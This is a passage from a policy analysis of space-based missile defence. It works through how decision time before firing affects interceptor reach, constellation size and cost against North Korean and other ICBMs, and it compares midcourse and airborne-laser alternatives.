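A 30-second pause shortens an interceptor's reach by 120 kilometres in every row, or 4 kilometres for each second. That is 15 per cent of the reach against the Hwasong-15 in the top row. Against the Hwasong-18 with the 165-second deadline it is 30 per cent, which halves the area an interceptor covers, because that area depends on the square of its reach. The same pause therefore increases the number of interceptors needed by much more against the missile that burns faster.

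These distances are slightly generous because they assume that the rocket ignites the instant the order is given and that the interceptor flies in a straight line to the intercept point. For a flight of 150 seconds, the formula gives about 520 kilometres, compared with 600 kilometres in the simpler model that Stein and colleagues use.

The physicists' own report also contains a discrepancy. It puts the reach in the top row at about 1,000 kilometres, but its stated assumptions can't produce that figure. An interceptor travelling at its full 4 kilometres a second from the start would cover only 880 kilometres in 220 seconds. The companion note doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it describes only interceptors launched from drones.

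The study group's constellation estimates fit a reach of 800 kilometres better than one of 1,000. The number of interceptors needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the reach, and the group finds that a 30-second pause against the Hwasong-15 raises that number by nearly 40 per cent. A drop in reach from 800 to 680 kilometres gives almost exactly this increase, while a drop from 1,000 to 880 gives less than 30 per cent. The 1,000 figure may just be a round number. The 2003 study used it as the upper end of the useful range for boost-phase interceptors in general.

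### Coasting towards a moving point

The booster burns out after 41 seconds, and the kill vehicle continues without it. If no time is spent deciding to fire, the kill vehicle then has about 180 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15, or about 80 seconds to reach the Hwasong-18. A 30-second pause for the decision would cut the time for the Hwasong-18 to about 50 seconds.

An interceptor fired 45 seconds after a Hwasong-18 launches leaves while the missile's first stage is burning and arrives while its third is burning. In between, the missile drops two stages and may turn, so the original intercept point is no longer accurate. Kleppner and colleagues assumed that external tracking systems would send the interceptor nearly continuous updates on its own position and the missile's, so it would need a working data link for most of its flight.

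By now the defender can learn much of what it didn't know at the moment of firing. Each stage burnout narrows down the type of missile, and the longer the last stage burns, the fewer targets the missile could be aimed at. This information comes too late to help choose an interceptor, but it could help the defender decide whether to continue the engagement if the system can call off a kill vehicle in flight.

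### Hitting a missile beside its flame

From far away, the kill vehicle can steer towards the missile's large, very bright exhaust plume. But the plume is mostly hot gas, and flying through it doesn't damage the missile. As the kill vehicle gets closer, it has to switch to tracking the missile's body, which is much smaller and cooler and sits right next to the glare. Engineers call this switch the plume-to-hardbody handover.

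Kleppner and colleagues judged that an infrared sensor alone could locate the missile only to within about 100 metres. The Hwasong-15 is 2 metres across, so a kill vehicle that relied on infrared would usually miss. They proposed adding a LIDAR, which forms an image from reflected laser light.

The laser has to find the missile's body early. At the 15 times gravity that the study group asks for, a kill vehicle takes about 1.2 seconds to shift its path sideways by 100 metres. The kill vehicle and missile close at 10 kilometres a second or more, so the correction has to begin when they are at least 12 kilometres apart. The distance must be greater in practice because the missile is also accelerating. A steering delay of a tenth of a second uses up another kilometre, which is why the group also wants a total response time below 0.1 seconds.

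Barton and colleagues found no fundamental obstacle to homing this accurately if the interceptor arrives in time, but they concluded that the kill vehicle would have to be substantially heavier than some proposals had suggested. Their 2003 design weighed 136 kilograms. Stein and colleagues report a 2026 estimate by David Wright, who allowed for newer technology and still arrived at 95 kilograms, about two thirds of it propellant and tanks. The whole interceptor that Booz Allen Hamilton proposed in 2025 was to weigh only 40 to 80 kilograms.

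Nobody has yet shown that the handover works. The Missile Defense Agency's Near Field Infrared Experiment, a satellite that operated from 2007 to 2015, carried a sensor to collect data on boosting missiles. Its designers originally meant it to fire a small projectile as well, but the agency dropped that part after critics called it a step towards weapons in orbit. In 2025, the American Physical Society still listed the handover and the final homing among the problems without a demonstrated solution.

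The study group expects a collision to end the missile's thrust, "though perhaps not immediately". The missile's range is growing so fast by the intercept deadline that a hit right at the deadline could come too late if the engine kept running for even two more seconds.

### What better sensors could save

Each of the physicists' two firing times consists of a wait for the missile to clear the clouds and a shorter period of tracking. Better sensors and software can shorten the tracking. Eliminating it, so that the defender had a firing solution at first sighting, would save 20 seconds against the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and 15 seconds against the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. This would extend the reach by 80 kilometres (10 per cent) against the Hwasong-15 and 60 kilometres (15 per cent) against the Hwasong-18.

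Any larger saving has to come from shortening the wait for the missile to clear the cloud. Stein and colleagues model release times of 45, 30 and 15 seconds, and the two shorter times depend on reducing that wait. The 30-second figure is Canavan's, and for 15 seconds they assume a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. They also infer from the results of the Congressional Budget Office's May 2026 cost estimate that the office used a release time of about 15 seconds, though it does not state one.

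Fifteen seconds after launch, by a rough calculation from the study group's models, the Hwasong-18 is a little over 2 kilometres up and the Hwasong-15 about 600 metres. Both are often still under cloud and climbing nearly straight up, so even a perfect sensor would have almost no heading to measure. To fire then, a defender would have to treat the launch site as proof of intent or accept the aiming errors that the National Research Council warned about.

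More satellites in low orbit would help with tracking because they are much closer to the missile than the older warning satellites, about 36,000 kilometres up. Machine learning might recognise a type of rocket from fewer readings. The American Physical Society mentions these "as-yet-unquantified" gains for both the trajectory estimate and the decision to fire, so some of the hoped-for time saving would come from handing more of the judgement to software.

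Writing in September 2026, Stein and colleagues still had to take their release time of 45 seconds from the 2003 simulations. To be generous to the defender, they applied it to liquid-propellant missiles as well. General Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", but Stein and colleagues could not tell from what he has disclosed whether it would shorten the release time. Lockheed Martin promises in *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) that early-warning satellites will alert defences "in seconds", but it gives no measured time, and an alert falls well short of a firing solution.

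## Decision time and the size of the constellation

The American Physical Society's study group found that allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at a solid-propellant missile more than doubles the number of satellites needed in orbit. A defender who wants that time has to buy the extra satellites years in advance.

### The absentee ratio

The interceptor's reach is the radius of a circle on the map around the point where it would meet the missile. An interceptor can reach the missile only if its satellite will be over that circle at the moment of impact.

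The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit for each one in range. If the interceptors are spread evenly, it equals the area they pass over divided by the area one of them can reach. Satellites in orbits tilted at 45 degrees to the equator pass over everything between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, about 360 million square kilometres. An interceptor with a reach of 400 kilometres covers a circle of about half a million square kilometres, so about one in 720 is in range at any moment. With a reach of 800 kilometres, the circle is four times as large and the figure is about one in 180.

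Stein and colleagues size their constellations this way, using a method that Canavan and Teller published in 1990. Their results follow from one formula:

interceptors needed = S × z × 4R² / r²

S is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius, and r is the interceptor's reach plus the radius of the launch area. The factor z is the share of the Earth's surface that the constellation passes over. It equals the sine of the highest latitude defended, so it is 0.68 for a constellation that reaches the northern edge of North Korea.

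This formula puts an average of one interceptor in range of each missile, so sometimes there would be two and sometimes none. The American Physical Society required at least one in range of every missile at every moment. It estimated that this would take 1,600 interceptors in orbit for a single Hwasong-18. With one in 720 in range at any moment, that is an average of about 2.2. The formula from Stein and colleagues gives about 480 interceptors for the same missile and deadline. Part of the gap arises because they assume an interceptor that reaches full speed at once, and most of the rest arises because their formula doesn't guarantee that an interceptor is always in range.

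### What 30 seconds costs

The first two columns of figures below are from the American Physical Society. The last column extends them to a full minute using the reach formula and the inverse-square rule, by which halving the reach quadruples the number needed.

| Missiles launched together | No decision time | 30 s to decide | 60 s to decide (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | about 800 |
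| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | about 3,300 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | about 8,000 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 10,000 to 11,000 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 100,000 to 110,000 |

The reach formula reproduces most of these ratios. Besides the rise of nearly 40 per cent for a pause against the Hwasong-15, it predicts that the Hwasong-18 needs four times as many interceptors as the Hwasong-15 when firing is automatic. (The 500 for a single Hwasong-15 looks like 550 rounded down.)

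It is less accurate for the Hwasong-18's pause, giving a factor of 2.05 compared with the published 2.25. The difference may be due to height. If the satellites orbit about 100 kilometres above the meeting point, the interceptor uses some of its reach to descend, which matters most when its reach is already short. Allowing for the descent raises the factor to 2.2. The same correction would raise the 60-second figures for the Hwasong-18 well above those in the table.

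Those 60-second figures describe a design that would hardly work. The interceptor would fly for 60 seconds and its rocket would burn for 41 of them, leaving the kill vehicle less than 20 seconds to find the missile and steer into it.

Each second of waiting enlarges the required constellation by more than the one before. The first adds about 1 per cent against the Hwasong-15 and about 2 per cent against the Hwasong-18.

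Once the interceptors are in orbit, their number limits how long anyone can deliberate before firing. Suppose the United States builds 1,600 interceptors to stop one Hwasong-18 with automatic fire, but an officer then takes 30 seconds to approve the shot. The average number in range falls from about 2.2 to about 1.1, so at some moments there is none. Against a lone Hwasong-15, the same constellation could wait 100 seconds after the first firing solution and still reach the missile, because the interceptor would have the same 120 seconds to fly as it would in an automatic shot at the Hwasong-18. Human approval is therefore quite possible against the Hwasong-15 but close to impossible against the Hwasong-18, and the defender would have to know early which missile it was facing.

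### Salvos

The defense needs another interceptor in range for each extra missile in a salvo, so a constellation for ten missiles is ten times as large as a constellation for one. The study group thinks North Korea already has ten or more nuclear-armed ICBMs or could field them within 15 years.

The satellites' motion brings fresh interceptors into range within about 200 seconds. If launches were always further apart than that, the defence would need only enough interceptors for one missile at a time, so an attacker has a strong incentive to launch faster. Stein and colleagues describe another tactic, in which mobile launchers wait further along the satellites' path and fire through the hole left by the interceptors used against a first salvo. They add that a constellation with several sets of orbits could account for this tactic.

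David Wright, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) that an attacker could add cheap boosters without warheads to a salvo, and that the defence could not tell these from real missiles by the time it had to commit. He doubts that firing at the first opportunity is wise, since so few interceptors are in the right place and one might be used on a missile that threatens nobody.

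Waiting could therefore offset some of the extra interceptors it requires. By the figures above, waiting 30 seconds would take fewer interceptors than firing at every launch if it let the defender rule out three out of ten Hwasong-15 launches, or six out of ten for the Hwasong-18. Nobody has shown that 30 seconds is long enough to recognise an empty rocket, and an attacker who knew the length of the pause would build decoys that passed as real missiles for longer than that.

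### Assumptions that keep the numbers down

The American Physical Society's counts are minimums. The Society assumed that every interceptor works perfectly, that one is enough for each missile, and that the attacker uses no countermeasures except the salvo itself. It also put all the satellites in orbits tilted at 45 degrees, which pass over North Korea but miss most of Russia's missile fields. Alaska and the northern cities of the other states go undefended.

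By the inverse-square rule, the earlier deadline for Alaska raises the number of interceptors needed against one Hwasong-18 from 1,600 to about 2,500 with automatic fire, and from 3,600 to about 7,000 with a 30-second pause.

Perfect reliability is the most generous of these assumptions. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success, a constellation that could fire only one at each missile would stop an entire salvo of ten about one time in nine. Firing two at each missile would raise that to about two times in three, if their failures were independent, but would require twice as many interceptors in orbit. Stein and colleagues also say that a defender who wants two shots at each missile should double their figures.

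An attacker can also shoot at the satellites first. China and Russia have both tested missiles that can hit satellites in low orbit. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. They caution that the Chinese and Russian missiles probably cost much more than the weapons in that study.

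### What the satellites would cost

To estimate the cost, the study group started with the 549-kilogram interceptor in its 2003 report and subtracted 30 per cent for progress in electronics and sensors, which gives about 400 kilograms. The part of the satellite that stays behind when the interceptor fires adds another 50 per cent, so a constellation of 400 interceptors weighs 240 tonnes.

Using prices from the National Research Council's 2012 study, the group assumed that each tonne of hardware would cost $19 million to $32 million, plus $13 million to $22 million to launch. The 400 interceptors for a single Hwasong-15 would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. The 5,500 that could meet ten Hwasong-15s with 30 seconds to decide would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. These sums cover only the first set of satellites. Thin air at such low altitudes drags satellites down, and Stein and colleagues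 expect that about a fifth of any constellation would need replacing every year.

At the same prices, the 30-second pause alone costs $29 billion to $49 billion against ten Hwasong-15s and roughly $380 billion to $650 billion against ten Hwasong-18s. (This is arithmetic from the study group's figures.)

Prices have fallen sharply since 2012, however. The study group notes that a Falcon Heavy rocket can put a kilogram into low orbit for about $1,400, a ninth to a sixteenth of what the older study assumed, and that Starlink internet satellites were expected to cost about $3 million a tonne, including launch. At Starlink's price, the pause would cost under $3 billion against ten Hwasong-15s and $36 billion against ten Hwasong-18s. But the group knows of no Pentagon purchase that has achieved such savings across a whole system. It also suspects that commercial mass production sacrifices some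 of the reliability that this kind of weapon needs.

An additional ICBM costs about $20 million, and the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times that to counter it. The group thinks the attacker would still have the cost advantage even if this estimate were off by a factor of ten.

### Other studies, other assumptions

The American Physical Society's 2003 study and the National Research Council's 2012 study both considered a single missile from a small country. The 2003 study used a fly-out velocity of 4 kilometres a second because it minimised the total mass in orbit. Slower interceptors are lighter, but the defence needs more of them, while faster ones need so much propellant that it cancels the mass saved by having fewer. The 2012 study used 5 kilometres a second.

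According to Defense News (2025), the Congressional Budget Office revisited the 2012 study and its own 2004 study when it advised senators on Golden Dome. Their estimates ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000. Launch accounted for $116 billion of the lower estimate and $335 billion of the higher, a little over 40 per cent of each.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton planned to fly 2,000 of its 40-to-80-kilogram satellites under the name Brilliant Swarms. Wright kept the number at 2,000 and asked how heavy each satellite would have to be to stop a solid-propellant missile that burns for three minutes.

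In the company's layout, 20 orbits each carry 20 groups of five satellites. To leave no gaps above 25 degrees of latitude, each group has to cover a radius of about 950 kilometres. With no decision time, an interceptor would need a fly-out velocity of 9.9 kilometres a second, and its satellite would weigh nearly 20 tonnes. With 30 seconds to decide, no interceptor could reach far enough, however heavy its satellite, because even one accelerating at 15 times gravity for the full 100 seconds would cover only about 735 kilometres.

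Wright then spread the 2,000 satellites evenly along their orbits, which shrinks the radius each must cover to about 500 kilometres. An interceptor that fires automatically needs a speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, and its satellite weighs 855 kilograms. A 30-second pause before firing raises these figures to 6.6 kilometres a second and 2,490 kilograms. The mass rises so steeply because a rocket has to carry the propellant it will burn later, so each extra kilometre a second multiplies the weight. This layout guarantees only one shot at a time from any one place, and five shots would take 10,000 satellites.

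Brilliant Swarms cannot be as light as proposed, because Wright's 95-kilogram kill vehicle alone weighs more than the company's entire satellite. Wright also considered a 240-kilogram satellite, three times as heavy as the heaviest one proposed. Even if 2,000 of these satellites were evenly spaced and no time were allowed for a decision, they would cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees of latitude. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites.

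Stein and colleagues' estimates from September 2026 cover much larger attacks. Stopping all 110 missiles from China's densest silo field would take about 33,000 interceptors, if each gains 4 kilometres a second and fires 45 seconds after the missiles launch. They put the cost at $142 billion up front and $28 billion a year after that, assuming $1.3 million for each interceptor, which they consider an extreme low. About 2,900 would be enough against the 34 silos at Dombarovsky in Russia, where the heavy Sarmat is due to replace older missiles. That figure is low partly because the estimate allows the interceptors an extra 100 seconds after burnout, during which most of the warheads would escape.

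The next table shows the effect of 30 more seconds in each of these studies. In the rows from Stein and colleagues, the 30 seconds are the difference between firing 15 and 45 seconds after launch, so they include time for sensors and computers as well as people.

| Study | Attack | Without the 30 s | With the 30 s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 34 Sarmats, counting warhead release | 2,400 | 2,900 | 20% |
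| American Physical Society | Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| Stein and colleagues | 110 Chinese missiles burning 190 s | 23,000 | 33,000 | 44% |
| American Physical Society | Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |
| Stein and colleagues | Four missiles burning 100 s | 3,800 | 9,100 | 139% |
| Wright | One missile burning 180 s | 2,000 satellites of 855 kg | 2,000 satellites of 2,490 kg | 191% in mass |

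How much a pause enlarges the required constellation depends mostly on how much flight time the interceptor had to begin with. The Chinese missiles and the Hwasong-18 have similar burn times, but a 30-second pause enlarges the constellation far less in the Chinese case because the baseline there is a shot at 15 seconds, which the physicists regard as impossible with known sensors.

The best-known official cost estimate is the $1.2 trillion in the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). It includes a layer of 7,800 interceptor satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Without that layer, the total drops to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026).

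The American Physical Society estimates that intercepting ten solid-propellant missiles would take 16,000 interceptors. If Stein and colleagues are right that the budget office assumed its interceptors could fire about 15 seconds after launch, that would explain much of the difference from the office's figure of 7,800. On their simple model, for a missile that burns 190 seconds, firing at 45 seconds would raise the 7,800 to about 11,000, and adding a 30-second pause for a decision would then raise it to about 18,000. Both results are calculations that depend on the 15-second inference being correct.

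The budget office also made a generous assumption about launch costs. It assumed $500 a kilogram and an average of $22 million for each satellite, Payload reports. Stein and colleagues used the current commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch, about $4,200 a kilogram. At the budget office's rate, launching a one-tonne satellite costs half a million dollars, so nearly all the money goes on building satellites. Because each satellite lasts about five years, the fleet needs four generations in 20 years.

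Other estimates vary even more widely. Sherman (2025), in *Griffin*, reports that Todd Harrison, a defence budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, found costs from tens of billions of dollars to several trillion, depending on the mission and how robust the defence has to be. Rehnstrom's *Space Based Boost Phase Interception*, from the US Naval Academy, optimises the constellation's layout with an integer linear program, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices. It looks for the fewest satellites that give the best result at the worst-defended launch site. Like the American Physical Society's rule, this measures a constellation by its weakest point, which an attacker would exploit.

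### The advocates' arguments

Supporters of space-based interceptors think these studies rely on outdated costs. Defense News published the argument in 2022 that steep falls in the cost of building and launching satellites might make the interceptors practical. The evidence supports them on launch costs. But the budget office's estimate shows that even a very low launch price doesn't make the system cheap if each satellite costs $22 million, so the dispute is now about the cost of the satellite. Booz Allen Hamilton's presenters suggested about $10 million. Stein and colleagues point to weapons the Pentagon already buys, such as the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that costs $27 million to $30 million. It is a much larger rocket built in small numbers, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of satellites built by the thousand.

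Lighter interceptors would cost less to build and launch. Garwin and another physicist, Theodore Postol, suggested that current technology could halve the mass of the 2003 design, while the American Physical Society allowed for a 30 per cent reduction. The disagreement is about the mass of the unfuelled kill vehicle, because the mass of everything else grows in proportion to it. In Wright's evenly spaced constellation, each extra kilogram of unfuelled kill vehicle adds about 28 kilograms to the satellite when firing is automatic, and about 83 kilograms when someone has 30 seconds to decide. Wright accepts that an interceptor built only for the boost phase could do without one heavy sensor and save about 3 kilograms. But even if its kill vehicle weighed half his 30 kilograms, the satellite would weigh more than 400 kilograms with no decision time, five times as much as the heaviest one Booz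 Allen Hamilton proposed.

A third saving comes from the choice of orbits. A satellite in an orbit tilted at 45 degrees spends about 14 per cent of its time between 40 and 45 degrees north, a strip that makes up less than 5 per cent of the area it passes over. A defence against North Korea alone can choose orbits that concentrate its interceptors at the latitudes where they would meet North Korean missiles. The American Physical Society accepts that this could in principle halve the number of interceptors, but doubts that the full saving is available, because missiles aimed at different American cities would be intercepted at quite different latitudes and the defender cannot know the targets in advance. The saving also disappears if the shield must stop Russian missiles too, because Russia's northernmost heavy-missile silos lie above 55 degrees. It therefore depends on which countries the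 shield is meant to stop, and the executive order does not limit them.

Advocates also question whether the defence has to be complete. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect the whole country all the time, and that the budget office had assumed the number and types of interceptors. On this view, a thinner constellation is still useful if it makes an attacker less sure of success.

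Wright answers that partial coverage amounts to no coverage, because satellites follow predictable paths and any country able to build an ICBM can track them. His argument holds for a planned attack. In his constellation of 240-kilogram satellites, the gaps between neighbouring orbits are more than 400 kilometres wide at 45 degrees of latitude, and the Earth's rotation would keep a launch site inside one for about 20 minutes. An attacker could wait for the next gap. Partial coverage is more useful against launches that are not timed to a gap, such as an accidental launch or one by an attacker that must fire at once or lose its missiles. It might also stop a few missiles in a very large simultaneous attack from many sites, though the American Physical Society warns that a single warhead getting through would be catastrophic.

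The most direct challenge to the physicists' numbers comes from two members of the American Physical Society study. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) argue that a defender need not wait for a precise track before launching. In their simulations, interceptors leave as soon as the defence identifies a threat and update the meeting point in flight, which substantially reduces the number needed. The interceptors' motors can vary their thrust over a wide range, saving some acceleration until the meeting point is clearer. This avoids much of the fuel problem that the National Research Council saw in early shots. The scheme depends on reliable early detection, a problem they leave for later work.

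Launching the interceptor early would also require an even earlier decision, when a person would know less. The alternative is to launch first and decide later whether to let the interceptor hit, which uses up an interceptor on every false alarm and requires a working radio link.

Better sensors would give the designers a similar choice. If the sensors produced a firing solution against a Hwasong-18 at first sighting, 15 seconds sooner than the physicists assume, the designers could either shrink the constellation from 1,600 interceptors to about 1,200 or keep all 1,600 and give an officer the 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

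## Intercepting later or from closer: midcourse, airborne laser and drone schemes

Besides adding satellites, a defender can gain decision time by intercepting the missile later, after its engines have stopped, or by placing the weapon closer to the launch site so that the shot takes less time. The Pentagon has funded work on both ideas and has returned to later interception under Golden Dome.

### The first hundred seconds after burnout

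Engineers call a hit soon after burnout an early intercept. The National Academies, whose research council wrote the 2012 study, use the term for the first part of the ascent phase. They use a different term for engagements after burnout but before the missile releases its warheads and decoys, when one hit could still destroy everything it carries.

The length of that period depends on the missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed release times for a range of American and foreign missiles and set 100 seconds after burnout as the cutoff for a useful early hit. Stein and colleagues report that the board considered even that cutoff too late in many cases, because most missiles release their first object well before then. The National Academies, citing a 2011 report by the board, write that the period can be "vanishingly short".

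The table shows how much a later deadline would help against the solid-propellant Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. It uses the reach formula for an interceptor that gains 4 kilometres a second and can fire 45 seconds after the missile's launch. The last column scales the American Physical Society's figure of 1,600 interceptors by the area each one can reach.

| Latest useful impact | Flight time with automatic fire | Reach | Longest wait that still leaves 400 km of reach | Interceptors in orbit, automatic fire |
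|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 s (just before burnout) | 120 s | 400 km | none | 1,600 |
| 200 s (30 s after burnout) | 155 s | 540 km | 35 s | about 900 |
| 270 s (100 s after burnout) | 225 s | 820 km | 105 s | about 400 |
| 945 s (midcourse) | 15 min | 3,500 km | 13 min | about 20 |

The fourth column shows how long a person would have to decide if the United States built all 1,600 interceptors. If a missile kept its payload attached for 100 seconds, an officer would have 105 seconds, whereas the same constellation allows no time to decide in the boost phase.

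With about 2,500 interceptors, the defence could wait to fire until the engines stopped, 125 seconds after the first firing solution. A 30-second pause in the boost phase would need 3,600. The officer would also know much more after the engines stopped. Gravity alone sets a coasting missile's path, so the defence can work out where the warhead will land and whether the rocket is a space launch.

A later hit has to do more, though. In the boost phase, any collision that stops the engine leaves the warhead short of its target, but after burnout the warhead already has the speed it needs, so wrecking the empty stage achieves little. The kill vehicle has to hit the warhead, or hit the bus hard enough to disable the warheads still on it. According to Stein and colleagues, if an interceptor hits an SS-18's bus just before the bus releases its last warhead, that warhead would probably still land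 in the interior of the United States, though off target.

A kill vehicle designed to home on rocket exhaust from hundreds of kilometres away would also need a different sensor to find a bus, which is far fainter than a burning rocket. A bus is still easier to detect and track than a warhead, according to the National Academies, and it manoeuvres with much less power than a boosting stage.

The biggest problem is that the attacker decides how long the payload stays attached. A missile with ten warheads needs time to aim each one, but a missile with one warhead has little reason to wait. Stein and colleagues assume that the single-warhead Topol releases its payload in negligible time. The same probably applies to the Hwasong-18 if it carries one warhead, which would make the 270-second row unattainable against the missile where the defender needs it most. The extra time is more realistic against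 heavy missiles such as the SS-18, which burn longer and are easier to hit in the boost phase anyway.

The Obama administration planned to shoot down long-range Iranian missiles soon after launch with ship-launched SM-3 interceptors and a land-based version in Europe. The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board for a study because of doubts that interceptors could reach missiles before they released their payloads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. In June 2011 Senator Richard Shelby told a hearing that the board's unclassified conclusion was that the plans were "simply not credible", as The Washington Times' *No early-intercept defense* (2011) reported. Interceptors in orbit would avoid some of that plan's geographical limits, but the missile would release its payload just as quickly.

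### Fifteen minutes in midcourse

Time is much less of a constraint if the defender waits until the missile has released its payload. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that a midcourse interceptor in orbit would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target, compared with under three in the boost phase.

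At 4 kilometres a second, an interceptor could reach about 3,500 kilometres in 15 minutes. Roughly one interceptor in ten would then be in range at any moment, instead of one in 720. These figures show only the rough scale of the change, because the calculation assumes a straight flight and the real path would bend with the orbit over 15 minutes. An officer could spend ten minutes on the decision and still have an interceptor close enough.

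The physicists object that by then the missile has released its decoys. They argue that any country that can build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead can also build decoys, and that nobody has solved the problem of telling decoys from warheads despite decades of work. According to the American Physical Society, an attacker can release balloons of aluminised plastic that look like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors, put the warhead itself inside a balloon, or vary the shape and temperature of every object so that none stands out. North Korea has already shown that it can deliberately break up a spent rocket stage, which would add debris that looks like a warhead on radar.

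By the figures above, intercepting missiles in midcourse instead of the boost phase cuts the number of interceptors needed by a factor of about 75. Decoys can cancel this whole saving, and balloons are light enough for a missile to carry many of them. If each missile released 75 objects that the defence could not tell apart, midcourse interception would need as many interceptors as boost-phase interception.

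The existing American defence against ICBMs has this difficulty. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and the American Physical Society says the military would fire four or five at each object it could not identify. At that rate, nine to eleven such objects would use up the stock.

Giving a person more time to decide doesn't solve the problem in midcourse either. In the boost phase, an extra 30 seconds can reveal a stage burning out or a missile turning. In midcourse, the decoys and the warhead coast together, so waiting ten minutes may reveal little more than waiting one. A defence could make better use of the time by firing once, checking whether it had destroyed the warhead, and firing again if necessary. The American Physical Society points out that the current system has never been tested this way and doesn't appear to have sensors that can reliably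 confirm a kill.

*Report recommends cost-effective plan to strengthen US defense against ballistic missile attacks* (2012) summarises the National Research Council's advice, which was nevertheless to concentrate on midcourse defence and stop spending money on boost-phase defence of any kind. The council wrote that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination", meaning picking out the warhead from decoys. It judged that better radars and longer observation offered a way forward on this problem, but saw no such way around the shortage of time in the boost phase. Its preferred midcourse system used interceptors on the ground. The physicists in Defense One argue that putting midcourse interceptors in space costs far more and does not reduce the decoy problem. They expect such satellites to need replacing about every ten years, half as often as the low-orbit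 satellites in most boost-phase designs. Interceptors in Alaskan silos don't need replacing because of orbital decay.

### The Space Force's midcourse request

Early in the programme, in June 2025, the Space Force requested information on interceptors for use above the atmosphere in either the boost phase or midcourse, according to the Arms Control Association. It started with boost-phase prototypes, however, and in November 2025 awarded several companies contracts worth under $9 million each, Bloomberg Government's *Space Force Awards Secret Contracts for Golden Dome Interceptors* (2025) reported.

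On 20 November the Space Force announced a separate competition for midcourse interceptors. Breaking Defense's *Space Force to solicit prototype proposals for midcourse space-based missile interceptors* (2025) reports that the notice offered several fixed-price agreements and gave little technical detail. Sherman's *DOD eyes midcourse defense Space-Based Interceptor, reaching for 'low-hanging' fruit* (2025) reports that experts regarded midcourse as the most achievable part of a space-based layer. The formal request followed on 7 December, with offers due 12 days later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Eyes More Space-Based Interceptors to Take Missiles Out Midcourse* reports that the request covered only interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, and excluded directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The Space Force expected to award contracts in February 2026.

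The public record doesn't show how the work was divided. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* reports a total of 20 agreements but doesn't say which companies are working on which phase. The flight tests due to start in 2027 should show more, because an interceptor's speed largely determines which phase it can work in.

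Defense Hub's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* summarises a 2026 paper by David Wright, the physicist whose estimates of satellite mass appear in the previous section. According to the summary, Wright concludes that a constellation of satellites as light as Booz Allen Hamilton's Brilliant Swarms would in practice be a midcourse defence.

A light satellite cannot carry much propellant, so its interceptor is slow. At 2 kilometres a second, it covers about 220 kilometres in the 120 seconds available against a Hwasong-18, but nearly 1,800 kilometres in 15 minutes. A slow interceptor is therefore nearly useless in the boost phase but can reach a target in midcourse. Wright calculated that even if interception were also allowed in the ascent phase, the company's layout would need satellites of 10,900 kilograms to give someone 30 seconds to decide, over 100 times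 the mass of the heaviest proposed.

Booz Allen says on its *Brilliant Swarms* page that the satellites would operate autonomously and hit missiles in "boost-ascent and early mid-course". It also promises to hit them before the warheads deploy. Both claims can be true only for missiles that are slow to release their payloads.

Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* quotes General Guetlein as saying that "we will not produce it" if the boost-phase version costs too much, because the programme has other options. If the programme keeps only midcourse interceptors, it largely loses both the need for near-automatic fire and the original reason for putting the weapons in orbit. Lockheed Martin, one of the companies building prototypes, argues for hitting missiles early because the threat becomes more complex in midcourse.

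### The Airborne Laser

A laser beam covers 600 kilometres in two thousandths of a second, so no time is lost to an interceptor's flight. The US military tried to exploit this speed with the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 that fired a large chemical laser through a turret in its nose. The beam heats one patch of a missile's casing until the metal weakens and the missile's internal pressure and acceleration tear it apart.

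The time this takes is called the dwell. According to the American Physical Society's 2003 study, a well-focused 3-megawatt laser would have to stay on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds, once the missile was above 60 kilometres. The laser could disable a liquid-propellant ICBM from about 600 kilometres away and a solid-propellant one from about 300. A solid-propellant missile is harder to burn through because its casing has to contain the pressure of the burning propellant. The beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the shorter range implies that a solid-propellant missile needs about four times as much heat on each square centimetre as a liquid-propellant one. With these ranges, the aircraft could have stayed 100 kilometres outside North Korean airspace.

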